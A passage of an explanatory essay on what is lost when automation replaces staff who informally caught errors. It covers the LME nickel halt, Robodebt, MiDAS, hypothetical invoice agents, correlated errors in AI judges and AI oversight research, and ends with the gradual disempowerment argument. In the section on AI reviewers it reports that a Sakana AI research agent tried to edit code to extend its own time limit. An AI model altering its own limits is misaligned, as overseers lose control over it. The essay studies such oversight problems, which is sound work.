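For practice, Bainbridge suggests letting operators run the process by hand for a short time in each shift or, failing that, train on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault they haven't thought of, so she would also teach general ways of solving problems. The most reliable systems may need the most training, because they give operators the fewest chances to step in. The LME introduced its wide band in 2017, but the band first stopped a trade on 7 March 2022, so the team in Hong Kong had one day's experience of it stopping trades.

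People also need time to absorb information. Bainbridge describes plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that feel. Information has to reach managers too. The LME's executives would have understood the price rise better if their screens had shown that the bands were off.

During the LME's night shift, two junior employees could remove the market's protection without asking anyone, but only executives asleep in London could stop trading. The market would have been safer if whoever was on duty could pause trading alone, and if switching off a safeguard required a second person's agreement.

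A stop button does not guarantee good decisions, however. In *Humans in charge of trading robots*, Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues ran market experiments in which students could trade by hand and through simple programs. Price bubbles were at least as large and as common as when everyone traded by hand, even when students could halt their programs at any time.

How much time people have to respond depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where it is simple and inexpensive. For failures that develop within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, and if that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. Knight Capital's runaway router needed an automatic stop. The nickel price took 79 minutes to rise from $60,000 to its peak, so there was time for a telephone call.

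People kept in reserve need an incentive to act, which is easy to overlook. NYSE market makers earned money from the auctions that kept them in practice, and they had a written duty to keep trading orderly. The Hong Kong team understood its job as letting genuine orders through, and the traders who contacted it wanted the same thing. Anyone who halts a market can expect complaints from people who wanted to trade, and if the price would have recovered anyway, the halt will look like a mistake. Unless managers have promised to support such decisions, the person on duty has good reason to wait.

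## Benefits decisions after caseworkers were removed

Government agencies have also used software to replace people who checked decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people that they had to repay benefits. In Michigan, a system called MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Both agencies had stopped asking staff to confirm a case before acting on it. In Australia, many of the remaining staff noticed the problem, but their managers overruled them.

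### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australians on income support reported their earnings every fortnight, and the law based each payment on what they had earned in that fortnight. Employers reported pay to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. For years, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, had compared the two records to find people it might have overpaid.

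A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, later investigated the scheme. According to its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. An officer checked the file and contacted the recipient and, if that did not explain the difference, required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The department might demand money only after these checks.

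Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and was meant to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. The department now sent recipients the tax office's figure and left them to explain any difference online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the figure, the software spread the income evenly over the period the employer had given, without anyone asking the employer when the person had worked.

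Suppose someone earns $26,000 in the first half of the year (in Australian dollars, like all the Robodebt figures here), then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The software calculates

$26,000 / 26 = $1,000

and treats her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including those in which she had no income. Suppose also that the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. An income of $1,000 would reduce it by $450, so the software finds an overpayment of

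13 × $450 = $5,850

The scheme's 10 percent penalty brings her bill to $6,435, although she owes nothing. If her employer had given the exact dates of her job, the software would have assigned $2,000 to each fortnight she worked and nothing to the rest, and found no debt. But employers only had to state the financial year.

The department wanted recipients to deal with this online because the planned savings depended on using fewer staff. It deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters. In the pilots, only about 40 percent of people made contact. *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, published by Self Employed Australia, includes the commission's conclusion that the department should have expected 60 percent of its planned reviews, or about 520,000 of the first 866,857, to produce debts that were probably wrong.

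In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its staff used to review that many files in a year. By late January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online system.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved another $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

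### What happened to staff who objected

Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer in Queensland, began writing to her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016. She said the department was asking staff to ignore evidence that people owed nothing, which amounted to asking them "to commit a fraudulent act" (quoted in Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*). In January 2017 the head of the department told staff that the department had not changed how it assessed income. Taylor replied that the head was being misled. The Canberra Times reports that senior officials then met Taylor and assured her they were considering her suggestions. She retired that July, convinced that nothing would change.

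Bannister's *‘Bizarre’ debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees* describes the evidence of a woman who had worked at Centrelink for more than 20 years. She said the department formally cautioned her and stopped her from serving customers with debt problems after she passed on her concerns about the debts. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, said managers told staff every time that the system was "working as intended".

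Anonymous employees told the commission that managers had threatened them or told them to keep quiet, and one reported being dismissed by the department for speaking out (Johnson (2023), in *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report*). These accounts are hard to check. Another compliance officer, Jeannie-Marie Blake, is suing the government over her treatment. She alleges that her team leader told her in 2016 to carry on, ask for a transfer or find a job outside the public service. The government denies receiving her concerns about the scheme's lawfulness (Neilson (2026), in *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*).

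Witnesses gave much of this testimony after everyone knew the scheme had failed, so they may have remembered their doubts as clearer than they were. Taylor's messages are better evidence because she wrote them at the time. The commission also found that the department's 2016 briefings to its minister left out staff concerns and reported record numbers of reviews and large savings.

### Automatic fraud findings in Michigan

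Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The software looked for discrepancies in claimants' records, sent them questionnaires, decided whether they had committed fraud, and began collecting money from them, including by seizing their tax refunds and wages. Claimants who sued also alleged a mistake almost the same as Robodebt's. They said the software spread a quarter's income over every week in the quarter, even when they had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them, according to an opinion of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

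Claimants had ten days to answer the questionnaire. Certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, and so did failing to reply, according to a later appeals court ruling on FindLaw. But fraud requires an intention to deceive, and someone might fail to reply because they have moved house.

People often quote an error rate of 93 percent for MiDAS. It comes from a first review of 22,427 cases that the computer had decided without staff between October 2013 and August 2015. According to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), reviewers found no fraud in 20,965 of them. The agency then reviewed every case from the same period in which it had charged a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. It published the results in Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of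 fraud determination cases* (2017):

| Review | How the agency had decided the cases | Number of cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | By computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Full review | By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Full review | By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review's lower figure for computer-only decisions suggests that the first batch was worse than the rest or that reviewers had become stricter. In most of the reversed cases, claimants had still been overpaid but had not meant to cheat. In others, the agency found that claimants had earned their quarterly wages outside the weeks when they claimed benefits.

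By August 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). By then some claimants had lost their homes or gone bankrupt.

### A bad rule, missing staff or managers who would not listen

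Robodebt's rule would have produced false debts whether staff or software applied it. In 2015 the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax office's figures when recipients did not respond. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal ministers approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income.

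Officers had used averaging before Robodebt, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient agreed that the result matched their actual earnings. Under Robodebt, the department treated the same calculation as proof unless the recipient could disprove it.

This rule did much more damage because the officers' checks had been removed. In the $26,000 example, an officer who asked for pay records would have seen that the job ended halfway through the year. Asking the employer was a formal control, part of the official procedure, and the department deliberately removed it to save money, whereas some checks on the trading floors disappeared because nobody had written them down.

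The informal oversight in Robodebt came from people like Taylor, who noticed that a result made no sense and told someone. The department still employed them but restricted what they could do. In January 2017 a Centrelink employee told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the software's results against evidence that recipients or employers had already supplied.

A manager could stop some automatic debts without changing the rule or hiring anyone. In 2014, Tenille Collins had been uneasy that nobody was testing the proposal with lawyers or outside groups. She later authorised staff to switch off automatic debts for people who did not reply. Staff did so in December 2016, and the process stayed off until late 2017. Collins told the commission that her superior screamed at her for about an hour when she admitted the decision, The Canberra Times reported.

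Senior officials also misled people who might have stopped the scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was preparing the 2015 proposal. It found that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, in 2017. The second official had emailed her own concerns about averaging in January 2015. The investigation found no corrupt conduct by four other people.

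The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the scheme's rules reflected the law, and ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. His review depended on information from the departments he was investigating, so it repeated their error despite appearing independent.

The evidence that Robodebt managers ignored warnings is stronger than the evidence that nobody was left to notice problems. In Michigan the missing staff may have mattered more, because the computer was deciding whether people had intended to deceive, and a caseworker could at least have asked them what happened.

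### Caseworkers make mistakes too

Michigan's own figures are a reason not to expect too much of caseworkers. Reviewers reversed about 9,900, or 44 percent, of the fraud findings that had gone to an investigator. This is roughly half the rate for computer-only decisions, but the investigators may not account for the whole difference, since the software may have referred stronger cases to them. The computer's suggestion of fraud may also have led them to make more errors than if they had seen the evidence without it.

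In the year to September 2016, judges overturned or changed 41 percent of the Michigan agency's decisions they heard on appeal. That figure probably overstates how often the agency was wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and hearings often bring out new facts. Staff had also made mistakes in claimants' favour. Before MiDAS, according to Carr, state auditors found that the agency may have missed millions of dollars in overpayments.

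Caseworkers can treat similar people differently. One former Centrelink employee described a caller who said she would kill herself over a debt of about $10,000. Staff cancelled it within about 55 minutes, while she was still on the phone. If this account is right, a caller with the same debt who hid her distress might have had to pay. Another employee wrote that they were so burnt out they stopped questioning decisions that were clearly wrong.

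Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. An officer might call the employer for a claimant he finds believable but not for one he distrusts, much as a specialist chose which brokers to give information to. The Michigan review did not compare how investigators treated different groups, so it could not show whether this happened. Researchers could test for it by giving many caseworkers the same file with only the claimant's name changed.

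Software applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule can still affect people very differently. Robodebt's income averaging was accurate for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but created false debts for people with casual or seasonal jobs. Software also lets an agency find every case to which it applied a faulty rule. Australia could identify hundreds of thousands of people to refund, which would have been much harder if thousands of officers had each made different mistakes.

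### Why complaints took so long to work

The other party to a mistaken trade has money at stake and usually complains quickly. Pit traders had to settle most disagreements before the next day's opening. A trade also needs two willing parties, so it doesn't happen if one of them does not respond. In the benefits systems, a recipient's silence led to a debt in Australia and a fraud finding in Michigan.

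Many people could not have complained quickly. The department used old addresses, and some recipients first heard of a debt from a debt collector. The notices did not explain how the debt was calculated. The department's website had advised people to keep payslips for six months, but the reviews went back about five years.

Benefit recipients also could not switch to another provider, as a customer who distrusts a broker can. The department could deduct a disputed debt from their payments or take their tax refunds. It also had less financial reason to catch errors than Knight Capital did in 2012. Knight was losing its own money and needed to stop its faulty router that day, while a false Robodebt counted as a saving until somebody disproved it.

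Even so, by December 2016, three months after the full launch, newspapers and social media were already full of reports of wrong debts, and the main body representing welfare organisations had written to the minister about averaging. The government took nearly three more years to stop the practice.

The department delayed the end of the scheme partly by settling complaints one at a time. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled several times that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal the rulings, although an appeal might have produced a more important one. Other recipients could not easily learn of the rulings because the tribunal did not publish decisions at this level. Two Federal Court cases finally forced the government to change its position.

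Harm to outsiders can go unnoticed in markets as well. Nasdaq's customers put up with wide spreads because each lost only a little on each trade and had nothing to compare it with. The more useful distinction is whether people can see a loss and refuse it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It called for important tribunal decisions on benefits to be published and for independent experts to have access to the rules behind automated decisions. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems. It wanted the benefits agency to consult frontline staff about new programmes and respond to their feedback, and senior executives to spend time serving the public. These changes would make problems easier to see and harder to ignore, but somebody with authority would still have to act. After Taylor emailed the head of her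 department in February 2017, averaging continued for another two years and nine months.

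## AI agents in place of staff: which checks are lost and what can replace them

Robodebt and MiDAS applied fixed rules, so neither could detect a result that made no sense. AI agents are more flexible. Most run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and they can read an email, compare it with older ones and ask a question before acting. An agent could take over some informal checks as well as the written steps, but an employer can only assign it those checks if someone knows what they were.

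### Nine reasons to keep a person

Many laws now require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in an automated decision. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that lawmakers rarely explain what this person is supposed to do. They identify nine possible roles, and one person can fill several at once. Most have a counterpart on the trading floors:

| Role | What the person is for | Example from the floors |
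|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fixing errors, bias and results that do not suit the case | A broker queries an improbable price |
| Resilience | Taking over or stopping the system when it fails | Market makers confer at the Procter & Gamble post during the Flash Crash |
| Friction | Slowing the process down | A specialist makes three frightened sellers wait |
| Accountability | Answering for the result | A broker pays a customer for an out-trade |
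| Justificatory | Giving reasons | A specialist explains that the order book is "a little heavy" |
| Interface | Connecting users to the system | A clerk takes an order by telephone and passes it to the pit |
| "Warm body" | Keeping a job | The Merc's members vote to keep Globex from competing with the pits |
| Dignitary | Showing respect for the people affected | No clear example |
| Stand-in | Showing that somebody has done something about a risk | No clear example |

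These roles need different powers. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who gives reasons must understand how the system reached its decision but doesn't need the power to change it. A "liability sponge", a person who is there only to take the blame, needs no power.

Of the nine roles that Crootof and colleagues list for a human in the loop, error-catching and sensemaking on the floors fit the corrective role, while steadying combined friction with resilience. Restraint does not fit the list well, because they define the human in the loop as someone involved in one particular decision, whereas brokers and specialists restrained each other over years of dealing. An employer who used the nine roles to decide which staff to keep could easily overlook restraint.

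Their example of error correction is Michigan's fraud system, which was wrong far less often when a person reviewed the case. When it later settled a lawsuit, Michigan agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud. Investigators had still been wrong in 44 percent of the cases they reviewed, so this promise offers little protection unless they also have the time and information to make fewer mistakes.

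### One invoice, three clerks and three agents

Suppose a firm receives a $48,000 invoice from its longtime packaging supplier. A receiving clerk enters the details, a matching clerk confirms that they match the order and the delivery note, and a payment clerk sends the money. But a fraudster has intercepted the invoice and replaced the supplier's bank account number with his own.

The firm's written procedure requires only that the documents match, so the payment should go ahead. The payment clerk holds it anyway because she spoke to the supplier on Monday and nobody mentioned a new bank. She calls the number she has always used and discovers the fraud. If three AI agents had been doing these jobs by the written procedure, the firm would have lost $48,000.

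The clerks' slowness also limited how much the firm could lose to a fault. If they pay 25 invoices an hour, averaging $2,000 each, a fault that goes unnoticed for an hour costs at most $50,000. Agents that pay 2,500 invoices an hour could lose $5 million in the same time. Software can replace this check fairly easily by capping how much money leaves the firm each hour and holding any payment to a new account for a day. The firm's bank may also question an unusual payment. But the firm loses the clerks' judgement about when a delay is unnecessary, so some honest suppliers will wait longer for their money.

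Software catches some errors better than clerks do. For example, it can compare a new invoice with every invoice the firm has paid and find a duplicate from three years ago. But agents can also pass errors to one another. If the receiving agent misreads one digit of an account number and the other agents rely on its version, they can't find the mistake, so each agent should read the original document. Suppliers still catch some errors too, but mostly underpayments, since they will complain sooner about being paid too little than too much.

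Sensemaking is harder to replace, because the payment clerk's suspicion came partly from a conversation that no file records. An agent with access to years of correspondence may notice a slightly altered email address that the clerk would have missed. It can also ask why the account number has changed, but if it writes to the address on the false invoice, the fraudster will answer. The firm can tell the agent to consult staff in the warehouse and the purchasing department, who still know the supplier.

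The clerks also restrain other people. A manager who wants to pay a friend's company for work it never did has to get the invoice past three clerks, any of whom might refuse or tell someone. With agents, he may only need to change an instruction. Software can make this harder by logging every change and preventing whoever changes an instruction or a bank account from also releasing the payment. Auditors may catch him after the money has gone. The clerks could fail too, since all three might have been his friends, and the brokers and locals in Chicago showed how colleagues can cheat an outsider and share the proceeds.

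### Agents that make the same mistakes

Like human checkers, AI agents add little to one another if they miss the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for AI judges, which are language models that decide which of two answers is better. They estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth with the formula

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

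Here *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. Three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were each right on 91 to 93 percent of 400 comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The panel was therefore worth

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges.

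Suppose the invoice agents behave in the same way, and each misses 8 percent of bad invoices. The share that any two of them both miss is

0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.048

Out of 10,000 bad invoices, two agents would let through about 480, compared with 64 if their errors were independent. Adding a third agent with the same overlap would leave between 150 and 480, depending on how the three sets of errors coincide, compared with about 5 if all three agents' errors were independent.

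Buying the agents from different companies may not help much. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models and found that errors were about as correlated between companies as they were among three models from Google. Smaller, weaker models made errors that overlapped less with those of other models, and adding five of them to the six leading models doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the weaker models were also wrong more often, and a majority vote of all 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for a vote of the OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI models alone.

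Voting can even reduce accuracy slightly. On 300 comparisons about safety, those three models were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right 68 percent.

Other studies find similar overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge and found that language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors.

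The highest figures need more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies on 568 yes-or-no questions. Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because when something unlikely happens, sensible forecasters working separately will all have given it a low probability, so their errors will be in the same direction.

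These studies also measure models against perfect independence, which clerks don't have either. Three clerks who learned the job from the same supervisor will miss some of the same errors. A firm choosing between clerks and agents would need to test both on the same invoices.

An agent may also be a poor judge of work like its own. The research group Epoch AI has tested models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. An invoice agent with the same preference may be too lenient on entries that a copy of itself prepared.

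Results like these go out of date quickly. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent in Hong's tests. About three weeks earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had reported 65 percent for the previous version. An agent's error rate can therefore change whenever its supplier updates the model, and an update may not improve it on every task.

### Right answer, wrong method

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory where scientists were testing AI agents on routine tasks. In one test, the agent had to find out whether fruit flies moved differently when a small light was on. It should have calculated each fly's average speed with the light on and off, then averaged across the flies.

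The agent's file was neat, and its figures were close enough to the correct ones to pass. When the team reviewed the steps, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that fly happened to move at about the average speed. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

This was a test, so no one was harmed. But anyone who checked only the answer would have trusted the agent with the next set of flies, which might include an atypical one. An invoice agent could make the same mistake by approving a bill because it matches last month's, without opening the delivery note. It would be right almost every month, so a check of past payments would make it look excellent.

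Reading everything an agent did is not practical either. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents had to find the two birthplaces of American presidents that are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a supervisor would need half an hour to read them all.

Ryo instead looked for a few signs that an analysis still made sense. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the agent has tracked them correctly, two lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn. He could see this at a glance, much as a trader could hear that the pit had become louder. But the graph would not reveal every error. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that overlooks this when moving data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame and still produce a plausible graph.

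The team also disagreed about how much to tell the agent in advance. Detailed instructions conveyed more of the scientists' method, and in one small experiment the agent did slightly better with them but cost more to run. If scientists have to write down every step, the agent saves them less work. Clerks would face the same problem if they had to write down everything they know about suppliers.

Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight requires people to know what an agent can and cannot do, observe what it is doing, control what it is allowed to do, and intervene in time. Many products offer a pause button or an approval prompt but little else, and someone who does not understand what the agent has done cannot tell when to pause it.

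None of the four parts covers the incentive to act, which the night staff at the London Metal Exchange lacked. Passi and Singh's advice to employers partly fills this gap. They recommend deciding in advance who may halt an agent, withdraw its access or demand that it redo the work, and treating this oversight as part of someone's job, with time set aside for it.

### AI traders in simulated markets

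Researchers can use markets to test what happens when many agents act at once. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the same 64 trading situations. They set aside the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the rest across models. The remaining parts were more alike in more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference to the similarity.

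If *σ*² is the variance (a measure of spread) of one trader's leftovers and *ρ* is the average correlation between traders, the variance of the average across *N* traders is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The first part shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. In this experiment, one model's variance was 0.021, and averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance below about 0.010.

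Ross and colleagues then built a simulated market for a single asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models with a noisy estimate of the true value gradually replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The more models took part, the more closely the price followed the true value. In this setting, the AI traders steadied the market as a good specialist was supposed to.

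The result reversed when every model received the same false commentary. In each round, the models received eight comments saying that the estimate of true value was 25 to 30 percent too high and that they should use a lower one. With this commentary, the price in a market of only AI traders was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of only random traders. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42 percent of the time.

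The experiment does not show that people would have done better, because no human traders took part. The random traders could not be misled because they ignored all information. In April 2025, many people bought shares on a false tariff headline that two newsrooms had repeated. The models also had instructions to follow the comments, so the experiment shows more about how easily someone could mislead agents that obey the text they read than about how well they judge news.

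*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) found that AI traders relied more than human traders on an asset's underlying value and did not produce the large price bubbles that humans did. The AI traders' strategies also varied less, which is dangerous if they are all wrong, though an advantage if they are right.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined trading agents designed by academic researchers. It fed models' decisions into a simulated market to find how many similar agents it takes to cause a crash. None of the designs it rated included the controls that market rules require. Commercial trading systems may well be safer, because brokers who give them access to American exchanges must comply with the market access rule.

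### What central banks are preparing for

Central banks worry about agents in real markets for much the same reason. Hall (2024), a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argues in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* that markets are resilient partly because people have limited and different abilities, so each trader notices some things and misses others. If AI traders can all process the same data, and investors move their money to whichever model performs best, that variety may disappear. Hall accepts that AI traders might be just as varied, but thinks this unlikely. He wants trading agents to have built-in loss limits, a human overseer and a kill switch. He also describes a safer compromise that some firms already used, in which AI looks for trading ideas and simpler, more predictable software carries them out.

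Two years later, Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change* that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She warned that this could change quickly and that relying on a person to approve every action an agent takes "is unlikely to be realistic". The alternatives she raised include kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse.

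The Bank of England is also working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) on BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), in which they will observe AI agents managing portfolios in a simulated market. One aim is to find out which design choices make agents follow one another. In March 2026, the Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

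### The case for AI reviewers

The engineered safeguards that replaced floor traders mostly compare a number with a limit. Even Citigroup's $4 billion limit in New York would have let through a mistaken order for $3 billion. An AI reviewer could check the order against the client's original trade, which required the bank to sell about $58 million of shares, and flag it as fifty times too large.

An AI reviewer could also read things that people ignore. With access to Knight Capital's records, it could have read all 97 emails that staff overlooked and found out what "Power Peg" meant. It does not lose concentration after half an hour, as Bainbridge's plant operators did, or become too burnt out to question a decision, as one Centrelink employee described. It also has no career to protect, so managers cannot frighten it into silence, as Robodebt staff said managers did to them.

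Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices and 20 of them are bad. The clerks have time to look closely at only 500, but they choose well, and those 500 include 10 of the bad ones. They catch 90 percent of those, or 9. An AI reviewer that examines all 10,000 and recognises only 60 percent of the bad ones catches 12, more than the clerks do, even though it is much worse at judging any one invoice.

Research on formal human oversight strengthens the argument. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein writes that studies consistently find that human overseers do not improve an automated system's performance, though he criticises many of these studies for drawing general conclusions from highly artificial experiments. The studies also concern people whose job is to supervise a machine, not clerks who notice something while doing their own work. Still, anyone who proposes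 keeping the clerks should have evidence that they catch enough mistakes to justify their cost.

The main difficulty is false alarms. If the reviewer in the example also questions 2 percent of the good invoices, it raises about 200 false alarms along with its 12 correct queries. Staff who find a real problem in only one of every 18 queries may start to dismiss them all, as Citigroup's traders did with pop-up warnings. The firm could ask the reviewer to investigate further before it alerts anyone, whereas a fixed limit cannot investigate. But then staff would hear only about the problems the reviewer chose to report.

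### What an AI reviewer would need

To replace informal checks, an AI reviewer would first need some independence from the agents it reviews. Evidence from Hossain and colleagues suggests that using a different company's model provides little of it. Giving the reviewer different information is likely to help more. Two of Citigroup's checks failed together because market data was missing. An AI that reviews invoices should read the original documents and confirm any new bank account through contact details the firm already had.

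Context is harder to supply, because people pick up much of it in conversation. A firm can give the reviewer old emails and records of past payments, and let it question the staff who deal with suppliers. The firm can also ask those staff to record what they hear, though this adds to their work and they won't always know what matters.

The reviewer also needs authority to stop a payment without anyone's approval, because a wrongly delayed invoice usually costs little, while a fraudulent payment may be impossible to recover. But the reviewer should not be able to release money or change its own limits. When the company Sakana AI tested an agent for scientific research in 2024, some experiments ran past a time limit. Passi and Singh recount that the agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. Limits should therefore be kept in a separate system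 that the agent cannot alter. A firm also has to consider whether agents should be able to refuse a manager's instruction, as a clerk can.

Finally, somebody has to bear the consequences of the reviewer's errors. A pit broker paid for his own mistakes, but an AI reviewer loses nothing when it approves a false invoice, and the firm may be tempted to blame the nearest employee. Crootof and colleagues describe how the US Navy did this after the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors. The captain had switched an unreliable navigation system to manual, not knowing that this turned off several safeguards. The Navy charged him with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same system.

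It would make more sense to charge the losses to whoever chose the agent and benefits from the savings. If the finance department keeps the money saved on clerks' salaries, it should also pay for the fraudulent invoices that the agents let through. Otherwise it has as little incentive to catch errors as the Australian department that counted false debts as savings.

### Removing people in stages

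No study has tested a complete method for replacing staff without losing their informal checks. But the evidence from trading floors, benefits agencies and laboratories suggests a sensible procedure, which the firm in the invoice example could follow.

It should begin by watching the work as people actually do it, for long enough to include busy periods such as the end of the financial year. Interviews are not enough. Clerks forget checks that have become habits, and if they know their jobs are at risk, they have reason to exaggerate the checks they remember. A log of every query is more reliable, and it also records mistakes that people stop before they leave any other trace. A few invented entries show what it might contain:

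| Who asked | What about | What prompted the question | Result | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving clerk | A bill ten times the usual size | She remembered earlier bills | Supplier corrected it | Software compares past bills |
| Matching clerk | A delivery note dated Sunday | He knew the warehouse was closed | Goods had not arrived | Agent checks the warehouse calendar |
| Payment clerk | A new bank account | The supplier had not mentioned it | Fraud | One-day hold and a call to the old number |
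| Payment clerk | A rushed request from a director | His tone was unusual | Genuine but paid late | A person decides |

For each kind of query, the firm can then choose a fixed rule, an AI reviewer or a person. If it keeps a person, it should write down which of the nine roles that person has and give them the powers that role requires. Some queries will turn out to be a waste of time, and the firm can drop them.

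Before anyone leaves, the agents should work alongside the clerks on the same invoices. The clerks should decide without seeing the agents' answers, since a computer's suggestion can influence the person checking it. The comparison shows what each side catches and how often both miss the same thing. The firm can add false invoices of its own to get more data. If an agent catches all 300 of them, this is encouraging but not conclusive, because an agent that misses 1 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score:

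0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Test invoices also cover only the frauds and errors that somebody thought of, so the firm needs the log of real queries as well.

The firm should then replace one job at a time, starting with a randomly chosen half of its suppliers. Similar staggered changes helped researchers study autoquote and the reopening of the NYSE floor. If losses rise among the suppliers whose invoices an agent now handles, but not among those the payment clerk still handles, the change to her job is the likely cause.

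The firm should compare the same figures before and after each stage, including wrong payments, false alarms, delays and supplier complaints. It should also examine how the agents reached a sample of their correct answers, because the fruit fly error could not be seen in the result. It should repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates the model behind an agent.

The last stage, when the experienced clerks leave, is the hardest to reverse. The firm should keep the clerks employed until the agents have been through at least one busy season, and decide in advance how large a rise in losses would make it bring a clerk back. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* points out that people keep the skill to oversee a task by doing it, so the clerks who stay need regular work without the agents.

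## Does human participation keep institutions accountable?

A clerk can protect a firm from fraud by refusing to pay a manager's friend for work the friend never did. Some researchers believe that governments and economies serve the public partly because millions of workers, taxpayers and soldiers can also refuse to cooperate. If they are right, replacing those people with AI could reduce the public's influence even if every AI system did its job well.

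Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out this argument at length. It rests on four premises:

1. Governments, companies and other institutions depend on human labour and consent.
2. This dependence restrains them, because they must treat people well enough to keep them working, paying taxes and obeying the law.
3. AI could remove the dependence by doing most of the work better or more cheaply.
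4. Formal controls, such as voting and regulation, would not fully make up for the loss.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing power. In the mild version, people stay rich but decide less and less. In the severe version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can no longer afford necessities. The argument assumes only that today's institutions broadly give people what they want and that nothing guarantees this, not that these institutions are just.

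### Taxes, soldiers and officials

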